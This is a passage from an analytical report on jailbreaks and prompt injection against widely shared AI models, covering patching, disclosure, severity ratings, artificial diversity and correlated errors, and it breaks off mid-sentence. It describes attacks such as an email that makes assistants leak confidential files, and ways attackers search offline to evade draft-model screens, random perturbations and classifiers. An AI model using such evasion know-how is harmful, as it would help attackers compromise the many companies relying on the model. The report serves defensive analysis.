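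Three months later AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. The six hours are the time one experienced team needed to succeed, while the 1,700 hours spent on Anthropic's defence are the combined effort of many bounty hunters, so the ratio of almost 300 doesn't measure the defences' relative strength. CNAS also doesn't say what access AISI had, which requests it tested or how detailed the answers had to be. AISI broke Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 within hours too, at least in single-exchange conversations.

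Comparisons by one team are more useful. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but took over seven hours to break the second. Davies attributed such gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. The gains were also narrow. One model took about five hours to break on questions about biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The team had broken every model it had tried, and Davies expected attackers to keep improving too.

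A longer time to break can protect users even if flaws never run out, because attackers have to pay for the search. Suppose a search costs $200 an hour and an exploit brings in $1,000 from each company. If ten companies use the model, the attacker loses money once the search takes more than 50 hours. If 1,000 companies use it, the limit is 5,000 hours. Finding a prompt injection that steals documents may take more or less time than finding a jailbreak, but seven hours is well below both limits.

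### Trying a prompt on small models first

Transfer usually helps attackers, but a defender can use it to detect them. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first sends an incoming prompt to small "draft" models, which write several possible answers. A safety classifier then reads the prompt and the drafts, and if the drafts are harmful, it blocks the prompt from reaching the large model. This works because jailbreaks made for a large model often affect small ones too, which is consistent with the contests in which attacks on robust models usually worked on weaker ones.

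Cai and colleagues used three automated methods to make 30,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at three large open-weight models, and tried the prompts on six small models with between 125 million and a billion parameters. For two of the attack methods, their detection method reduced the share of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with a classifier that read only the prompt. It also missed 17.4% fewer on average than a classifier that waited for the large model's answer, and took 97% less time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Like both classifiers, it handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly. The improvements varied so much between combinations of models and attacks that the averages are a poor guide to any single deployment, and the large models dated from 2024.

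The method fails when a jailbreak doesn't transfer from the large model to the draft models. A small model may not understand a request disguised in a complicated way that a large model can understand, and may reply with harmless nonsense. An attacker who knows which draft models a company uses can also download them and search for a prompt that jailbreaks the large model but not the small ones. Needing to meet both conditions makes the search harder, but the attacker can still do all of it offline if the large model and the classifier are open-weight too.

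## Does a patch hold, and does it reach every copy?

Some attacks will get past this testing and screening, and the developer then has to patch a model that people are already using. A patch is any change to a model, its classifiers or its surroundings that stops a known attack. Suppose the vendor in the email example learns on Monday afternoon that a message is making assistants at 1,000 companies send out confidential files.

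The vendor can't stop this attack by closing accounts, because the accounts involved belong to the victims. Closing the attacker's account is the quickest response to many other jailbreaks, though the attacker can open another. The vendor could reject any email that contains a telltale phrase, but the attacker could reword the message. It could add a warning to the model's instructions, though adaptive searches have beaten such warnings. It could switch off the assistant's ability to send files, which would stop every attack of this kind but also every legitimate use of the feature. It could also retrain the safety classifier or the model itself.

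| Patch | Time needed | Variations on the attack that it stops | Harmless requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Minutes | None from other accounts | Few, apart from mistaken bans |
| Rejecting a text pattern | About an hour | Few | Few, if the pattern is specific |
| Changing the instructions | Hours | Some | Hard to predict |
| Removing a tool | Hours | All that need the tool | All that need the tool |
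| Retraining a classifier | 16 hours to several weeks | Many | Few or very many, depending on its breadth |
| Retraining the model | Weeks or more | Many, if the training generalises | Hard to predict |

The times for classifiers come from companies' own reports, and the others are rough guesses.

### Patching from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that no defence against jailbreaks had held for long, so they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each type. They tested how well this works when the developer has seen very few examples.

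The researchers tested six published jailbreak techniques on three models, each behind the same safety classifier. For each technique, the defenders saw as few as one successful attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using these examples, including matching text patterns, adding text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack, and retraining the classifier.

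Retraining the classifier worked best. Given one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen, such as a request hidden in a different code. Text patterns also did well on the original techniques but much worse on variants. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier still let through 12% of attacks on average, compared with about 1.3% with all of them.

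Retraining barely increased the number of harmless requests the classifier blocked. But the classifier had trained on harmless requests from the same collection used in this test, so it would probably block more of them in real use. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker could search for one that beats the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response system works may design attacks around it.

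Somebody also has to notice the first example of a new attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that treats inputs unlike its training data as possible attacks and learns from them. It recognised 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and needed a median of two updates to block all attacks of a new type. LlamaGuard had stopped as few as 12% of attacks it hadn't seen in training. But harmful requests in ordinary words and prompt injections written like normal business emails don't look unfamiliar.

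By 2026 at least one company was routinely patching its classifier this way. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs some of them. Staff first confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new harmful topic, such as help with gambling, the harmless conversations are about the same topic, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every mention of it. The system then adjusts the mix to focus on the current classifier's mistakes, because a classifier facing an unfamiliar threat tends to either block almost everything or miss almost everything.

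A patch at Sangfor now takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months from April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over. At the old rate of three or four a month, Sangfor would have handled six to eight. The process starts only when staff confirm a threat, so these times exclude however long an attack goes unnoticed.

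### Which copies get the patch

The provider of a hosted model can install a new classifier on its own servers, and every request then passes through it. A retrained model can take longer to reach everyone. Many companies pin their software to a particular version of the model so its behaviour won't change unexpectedly, and they keep the old version and its flaws until they switch or the provider retires it.

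Providers sometimes delay a fix deliberately. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a change that blocks a common method of distillation, but only for new developer accounts. Because the change will break some customers' software, existing accounts will get it with future models. Until then, a distiller with an old account can presumably keep using the method.

Nobody can recall downloaded open-weight models, and how much a patch helps depends on the attack. Someone who wants to jailbreak the model can keep the old version or remove the classifier, so a patch achieves almost nothing. A company exposed to prompt injection wants the patch, but has to hear about it, test it and install it. If 5% of the companies still using the flawed version install the new one each day, the average company is exposed for about 20 days after the release, and about 215 out of every 1,000 are still exposed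 after 30 days.

Releasing a patch can also help attackers. In a post about its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit for ordinary software from a security patch. With an open-weight model, an attacker can download both the original and patched versions and look for inputs that work only on the original.

### Counting deployment-days

A simple way to compare patches is to multiply the number of vulnerable deployments by the number of days they stay vulnerable. If 1,000 deployments share one model and the developer fixes it in 3 days, the total is 3,000 deployment-days. Suppose instead that the deployments are split evenly among five models and the flaw affects only one of them. If that model's smaller developer takes 20 days to fix it, the total is 200 × 20, or 4,000 deployment-days. The shared model has the lower total, even though five times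 as many deployments were vulnerable.

In general, let *m* of *k* equally popular models have the flaw, and let *T*₁ be the time to fix the shared model and *T*₂ the time to fix each affected model in the diverse population. Sharing gives fewer deployment-days when

*T*₁ < (*m* / *k*) × *T*₂

If a flaw affects one of five models and takes 20 days to fix, a shared model would have to be fixed within 4 days to do as well. If the attack transfers to a second model, the limit rises to 8 days. If all five have the flaw, diversity gives no protection, and whichever setup is fixed sooner does better.

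The fix time should include the time before anyone notices the attack. If the attack goes unnoticed for *u* days in both populations, the totals are 1,000 × (*u* + 3) and 200 × (*u* + 20). These are equal when *u* is 1.25 days, and the shared model does worse if detection takes longer. A shared model therefore needs quick detection as well as a quick fix. Its provider may detect attacks sooner because it sees more of them.

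The rule compares single incidents, but five models also give attackers five places to look for flaws. If attackers found flaws in each of the five as often as they would in the shared model, the diverse population would have five incidents for every one in the shared population, for a total of 20,000 deployment-days against 3,000. Sharing would then be better whenever its fixes were faster, by any margin. If attackers could run only a fixed number of searches, the original rule would still apply.

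Counting deployment-days also assumes that every day of exposure is equally harmful, which is a more serious problem. An attacker who has finished searching offline can email all 1,000 companies at once. If the harm happens in the first hour, the attack harms 1,000 companies when they share a model and 200 when the population is diverse, and fixing one in 3 days and the other in 20 doesn't change those numbers.

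For attacks that arrive more gradually, suppose each vulnerable company waits an average of *w* days for the attack to hit it, with the same chance of a hit at every moment. By the time of a fix after *T* days, the expected number of victims among *n* vulnerable companies is

*n* × (1 − *e*^(−*T*/*w*))

| Average wait before a company is hit | Victims with one shared model, fixed in 3 days | Victims with five models, one affected and fixed in 20 days |
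|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 days | 259 | 173 |
| 100 days | 30 | 36 |

The shared model does better only if the average wait is more than about four weeks, which is a much harder condition to meet than one would expect from the deployment-days. With an average wait of one hour, the shared model's developer would need to stop the attack within 13 minutes to limit the number of victims to 200. Retraining a classifier takes far longer, so only an automatic block could be fast enough.

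### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak took one of the most capable hosted models offline for everybody. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, with strong safety classifiers, went to the public. A source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection.

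On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different account from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused.

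The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., three days after its release. The government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

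Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. According to Techzine's *Fix this code*, however, she thought no jailbreak had occurred. The article adds that more than a hundred security experts wanted the order rescinded.

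The government's case is harder to assess because the government published no evidence. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Nolan mentions a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

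Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the first statement. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This supports the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, but Anthropic both made the claim and chose the tests.

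Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The 18 days include negotiations and government testing, so they don't show how long the patch took.

The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic published no figure for variants. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, similar patches worked less well on variants. It's also unclear how much the block prevented, because blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

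The patch made Fable flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Its safeguards were already broad at launch, when it blocked almost all questions about biology. In a small anonymous test published on the site seconds0, it refused 43 of 120 ordinary academic questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Narrowing the biology classifier took several weeks of rewriting its rules and retraining it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

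The cybersecurity safeguards later became narrower too. Fable 5.1 interrupts coding sessions about 60% less often, partly because Anthropic now lets it look for software vulnerabilities, though it still can't write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

If all 1,000 companies had relied on Fable, they would have lost 18,000 deployment-days of service during the suspension. With five equally popular models and only one suspended, the loss would have been 3,600. Many customers lost less in practice because they could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't affect. Politicians abroad still saw the suspension as a warning. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because no government can switch off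 copies that companies have already downloaded. Developers can't repair those copies either, for the same reason.

### When the fix causes the failure

A central patch can also cause damage itself. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, to help them detect a new attack technique. A mistake in the update made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers couldn't start properly to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

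Mac and Linux computers running Falcon kept working. Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind so that others would discover any faults first, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike sent these updates, which it called "Rapid Response Content", to everyone quickly because new attacks spread quickly.

A provider could reverse a faulty classifier more easily, since it runs on the provider's own servers. Until it did, though, the assistants at all 1,000 companies might reject every email or let every attack through. The usual precaution is a staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted for these updates afterwards. Suppose a patch is ready after three days, and the provider gives it to ten companies a day before the rest. A faulty patch would then harm ten companies instead of 1,000, but a working one would leave the other 990 exposed for an extra day,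 raising the total from 3,000 deployment-days to 3,990. The five separate models had a total of 4,000, so the delay removes nearly all of the shared model's advantage.

### One flaw, several providers

When an attack transfers between models, the person who finds it has to tell several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that this is often impossible to do safely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow them to tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

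Both authors, Adam Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, have a stake in this question. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as the 2024 experiments found.

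After the Fable episode, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about flaws.

The CERT Coordination Center has been a neutral coordinator for ordinary software since 1988. It takes a report, contacts every affected vendor and helps them agree on a publication date, so no single vendor can suppress the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would also grade reports, pay researchers and publish how long each developer took to fix its models. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the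 CERT Coordination Center.

Coordination of this kind works best when the coordinator can reach everyone who has to act. Five providers of hosted models can patch in secret and announce the flaw together, although the first four to finish must wait for the last before explaining their patches. A coordinator can't privately warn the thousands of companies running an open-weight model, because nobody has a complete list of them and any notice sent that widely will also reach attackers. The embargo therefore has to end before most of these companies have installed the patch.

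### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

During the dispute over Fable, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify a shutdown. Two proposals for rating jailbreaks appeared within weeks, one from CNAS and the other a draft by Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
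| What does the attacker gain? | Capability beyond existing tools | Danger of the content, and whether it is available elsewhere |
| How widely does it work? | Number of different offensive tasks | One prompt, one field or several |
| How long an interaction does it work in? | No separate score | One exchange, a conversation or a long agent task |
| How hard is it to use? | Effort and skill needed to turn it into an attack | No separate score |
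| Who can get it? | How easily an attacker can find it | From one expert team to anyone online |

Anthropic's draft adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick patch exists, but can't lower it. If the attacker gains no new capability, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

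The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably also be level 0, since Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things. It would score high for ease of use and ease of discovery, but those scores would not count. The rule is reasonable, but the company that proposed it had just lost its main product for 18 days over a jailbreak that would probably get level 0 under that rule. The draft also leaves unclear how to rate a jailbreak that works on every leading model. If the other jailbroken models count as existing tools, each developer could give the jailbreak a low rating because it also works on competitors' models.

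CNAS wants the government to make its own assessment through a standing process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. The response could then range from a patch, through measures such as identity checks, to cutting off public access. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality in June, it could have obeyed the order without suspending American customers.

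Neither scale counts how many deployments an attack reaches. For a jailbreak this makes some sense, because an attacker who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one working copy of the model. But the message in the email example does more harm with every company it reaches before the patch does. A scale for prompt injections would need to include how many deployments fail together and how quickly the attack can reach them.

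## Can copies be made different enough to spoil the search?

A patch helps only after somebody has noticed an attack, whereas artificial diversity works in advance. The supplier deliberately introduces random differences between copies. These leave normal behaviour unchanged but should make an exploit built on one copy fail on the others. Birman and Schneider recommended artificial diversity against technology attacks, which exploit a developer's error present in every copy.

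In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued that computers are more alike than they need to be. A programming language leaves many details open, such as where in memory a program keeps each variable. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, usually settle these details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues wanted compilers to settle them at random.

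They tested the idea on a buffer overflow, an attack on programs that reserve a fixed amount of memory for an input without checking the input's length. The attacker sends an input that is too long, and the excess overwrites a nearby number that determines which instruction the program runs next. The attacker has to know how far away that number is, which is easy to find out on an identical copy. The researchers changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of 8, to every sizeable block of memory. This stopped an attack on a Linux printing program and had a negligible effect on the speed of two test programs.

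With only eight possible amounts of padding, an exploit built for one computer would work on about 125 out of 1,000 if it depended on one padded block. An attacker who could try all eight versions would get into the rest. Padding also doesn't stop attacks that don't depend on distances in memory, such as those that exploit bad settings.

Later systems randomised the locations of whole sections of a program's memory. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* describes an attack that still broke into a web server on a 32-bit Linux system in 216 seconds on average, because there were too few possible locations. With 65,536 possible locations, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the program keeps the same layout. Choosing a new layout after every guess only doubles that number. Newer 64-bit systems can have hundreds of millions of possible locations, which makes guessing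 impractical, but a separate flaw that leaks one address may reveal the rest.

So random layouts give only probabilistic protection, and only while the layout stays secret. They clearly help against offline search, though, because an attacker can develop most of the exploit in private but has to guess the target's layout online. Wrong guesses tend to crash the program, which a defender can notice.

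### Two copies that have to agree

In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues describe a defence that doesn't need the secret. They run two versions of a program side by side on the same input. One version uses only memory addresses that begin with a 0, and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. If an attack relies on a particular address, that address will be invalid in one of the versions. That version crashes, and a monitor stops both before either can send anything out or change a file.

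A complete copy of this system doesn't help an attacker whose input must name a full address, because no such input works on both versions. Attacks that use distances between addresses still get through, and stopping other types requires other variations. Cox and colleagues built a variation that catches injected code, for instance, but not attacks that reuse code already in the program.

The method also requires more computing power. On a busy web server, running both versions cut the data served per second by 48%. When the server was less busy, replies took about 18% longer.

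When the monitor catches an attack, the system shuts down, which Cox and colleagues count as a success. That is reasonable for a company protecting a secret. But an attacker who wants 1,000 hospitals to stop working only needs to crash their software, and one input could do that if they all ran the same pair of versions.

### What could differ between copies of a model?

The closest equivalent for a model would be to rearrange its internal numbers without changing its answers. The proof by Gupta and colleagues uses networks rotated in this way, but a malicious email that worked on one copy would work on all of them.

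Software diversity works because an exploit relies on details, such as memory addresses, that ordinary users never depend on. But a prompt injection relies on the model's ability to read text and follow instructions, which ordinary users also depend on. Any useful variation therefore has to change how the model responds to attacks but not to normal work, and nobody can specify exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

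One approach is to make several copies of each incoming text, swap some characters in each at random, run the model on all of them and use the majority result. This should ruin an optimised string that depends on exact tokens, but a persuasive request still makes sense with a few typos.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested random changes to copies of a prompt, along with six other safeguards, on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The main attack combined stock sentences into fluent prompts and kept the combinations that worked best. It succeeded on 74% of harmful requests without safeguards, and on 65% with four copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters swapped. On Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, the random changes made no difference in a test on identical inputs.

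An attacker who knows about the random changes can also include them in the search. Instead of scoring a draft once, the attacker scores it under *m* random changes and keeps the draft with the highest average:

*S*(*x*) = (1/*m*) × Σ *success*(*x*, *rⱼ*)

where *rⱼ* is the *j*th random change. With *m* = 20, the search of 256,000 trials described earlier grows to 5.12 million. At the price AISI paid per query in its cheaper search, that would cost about $1,300. Random changes therefore make the search more expensive, but for an attacker with a private copy the expense is modest. If the software makes new random changes each time, the attacker can also send the same message repeatedly and wait for a favourable draw.

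### Secret instructions and private classifiers

A vendor could also give each of the 1,000 companies different secret instructions. The attacker wouldn't know any company's instructions, but might know roughly how the vendor writes them. Suppose the attacker generates 100 sets of instructions in the same style and finds a message that works with 80 of them. If the imitations resemble the real ones, the message should work at nearly 800 companies. Secrecy protects a company only if its instructions are unlike any the attacker tried.

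Different instructions can also make some copies easier to attack, since the experiments with personalities showed that harmless wording can strengthen a jailbreak. A vendor that chose instructions at random would give some customers weaker protection than others without knowing which. Some of the secret instructions would also leak through public configuration files or the model itself.

The evidence for private safety classifiers is stronger. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a classifier with eight billion parameters cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. No other safeguard reduced it nearly as much, and five of the seven had no measurable effect. But when a second language model wrote and revised the attacks, 19% got past the classifier, with only a thirtieth of the main attack's search budget. The attackers knew what the safeguards were, but for one of the seven, the researchers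 lacked the resources to run a search that adapted to it.

Keeping the classifier private should help further, because the attacker can't test drafts against it offline. The attacker can still learn about it online, as the researchers who copied Proofpoint's email ratings did, and AISI defeated two hosted systems using only their responses. But if every company has its own classifier, the attacker has to repeat this work for each one. At AISI's costs of $210 to $330, learning about 1,000 classifiers would cost $210,000 to $330,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for one shared classifier, and would leave 1,000 trails of suspicious queries instead of one.

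However, a thousand separate classifiers would have to miss different attacks, and most small companies couldn't build good ones. Suppose each company's classifier independently stops 90% of attacks. An email that works on the shared model would still get through at about 100 companies, twice the 50 victims an attacker needs to recover the cost of a $50,000 search. If all the companies trained their classifiers on the same public collection of jailbreaks, the email might get through at nearly all of them.

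A detector's score on ordinary tests can be a misleading guide to how well it stops attacks. One of the other safeguards read the model's internal activations. On ordinary tests, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 93% of the time. But it stopped none of the attack prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones.

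### Training models to fail differently

A developer could train several versions of a model and give each company one of them. The cheap way is to repeat only the final stage of training, with the examples in a different order. When Chang and colleagues did this, the strongest jailbreaks kept 99.4% of their success rate. Even repeating all of training, which is far more expensive, reduced their success rate by only about 7%, or about 8% if the training text also changed.

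Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically when retraining helps. They consider *k* models trained on one dataset and ask how likely all of them are to be wrong about the same case. A second training run may avoid errors that come from random choices during training, but no number of runs will fix errors that come from something missing in the data.

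Suppose that one kind of case makes up a share *p* of all cases, and that the dataset has *n* examples. The chance that it contains none of that kind is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 10,000, this is 37%, and all *k* models may then fail together on such cases. With five times as much data, it falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can lower the chance of a joint failure. They consider accidental errors, such as several banks wrongly refusing the same borrower. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for the kinds of input missing from the training data.

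Developers can also combine different models and let them vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that grade other models' answers, where an attacker hides a prompt injection in an answer to change its grade. Attacks succeeded 39% of the time against committees of three models, 27% against five and 19% against seven.

The drop is suspiciously large, which weakens what looks like good evidence for diversity. If the committees decide by simple majority and their members fail independently, a success rate of 39% against three models implies about 43% against each one. A committee of five such models should fail 37% of the time, and a committee of seven 35%. The larger committees may have included models that are harder to fool, or the attacks may have been less well adapted to them.

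### Twenty-seven programs and then forty-eight

Buying from several vendors is the simplest way to get different models, but separate developers can make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, engineers of safety-critical systems hoped that several teams could each write a program from the same specification and that a majority vote would correct any one team's errors.

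Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Some, for example, forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

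Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entrance test of 200 cases. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance, a ratio of 3.7. This isn't comparable with the 1986 ratio of ten, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and raised the expected number. Among the Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155.

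Many of the AI programs made the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the coding tool often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

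Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, the average number of failures dropped from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But these were random tests, and an attacker needs only one input that works. At least one input caused a failure in 21 of the 48 single programs (44%) and 5,452 of the 17,296 groups of three (32%). Voting therefore cut random failures by two thirds, but the share of systems an attacker could break by only about a quarter.

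### Do different vendors' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies.

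Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The agreement can still have a large practical effect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random.

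*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a similarity measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its preliminary analysis suggests that training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading. It did not establish whether the cause was shared training data, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human graders.

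None of these studies involved attackers, and two models that make the same mistakes in an exam may still fall for different attacks. In the 2026 contest, most attacks that had worked on other vendors' models failed on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that wants independence should measure it for the models it plans to use. For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the rate at which a checking model misses the writing model's flaws by the rate at which it misses other flaws. If the checker misses 30% of the writing model's flaws and 10% of other flaws, the ratio is 3, and the checker is much less independent than one might expect of a model from a different vendor. Models from different vendors usually have different safety training, but much of their public training data will be the same.

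### Packaging several algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue for sharing algorithms while accepting that diversity has value. They mostly discuss hiring. If every employer uses a different algorithm, the employers together have more information about the applicants than one algorithm would. But someone could combine those algorithms into one that averages their scores, and every employer could use that. In principle, the combined algorithm can always do at least as well, because it could reproduce the decisions the separate ones would have made.

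Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 applicants whose true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm estimated that quality with a random error of 0.5. The combined algorithm chose slightly better applicants than separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm was clearly worse than both. Averaging *k* independent errors divides their typical size by √*k*, so averaging ten algorithms reduces an error of 0.5 to about 0.16. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real algorithms make correlated errors and that combining them may be impractical.

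They also consider applicants who try to game the system. Their argument assumes that a trick works on only one algorithm. Such a trick barely changes an average of ten, so applicants may do better to improve their actual qualifications. But an attacker with a copy of the whole package can search for an input that raises the average itself, and errors on an input chosen this way don't cancel out as random ones do.

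The argument still partly holds against such an attacker. Suppose there are five models, each with a 10% chance of being broken in a year. The 1,000 companies could either divide evenly among the five or all use a package that acts only when at least three of the five agree.

| Arrangement | Average victims a year | Chance that all 1,000 are victims |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models that fail independently | 100 | 0.001% |
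| Shared package, same models | 9 | 0.9% |
| Separate models with a 2% chance of a common flaw | 100 | 2% |
| Shared package, same models | 25 | 2.5% |

The package greatly reduces the average number of victims, whether the separate models fail independently or share a flaw. But if they fail independently, the package makes total failure hundreds of times more likely, because one successful attack breaks every copy and the package has the lowest possible SAR. If they share a flaw, separate models hardly protect against total failure, so the package is better on average and almost as good in the worst case. The models' independence therefore matters more to a regulator worried about losing every hospital than to a single company.

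These figures assume that breaking a package is the same as breaking three models separately. It could be harder, because one text has to work on all three at once. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their seven safeguards together, more attacks got through than the separate results had implied, wherever the data were good enough to tell. The combination also refused 83% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with a predicted 60%. Such tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals.

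### Layers within a company and differences between companies

Layers within one company reduce the chance that an attack gets through there. If two layers let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same input, both fail with probability

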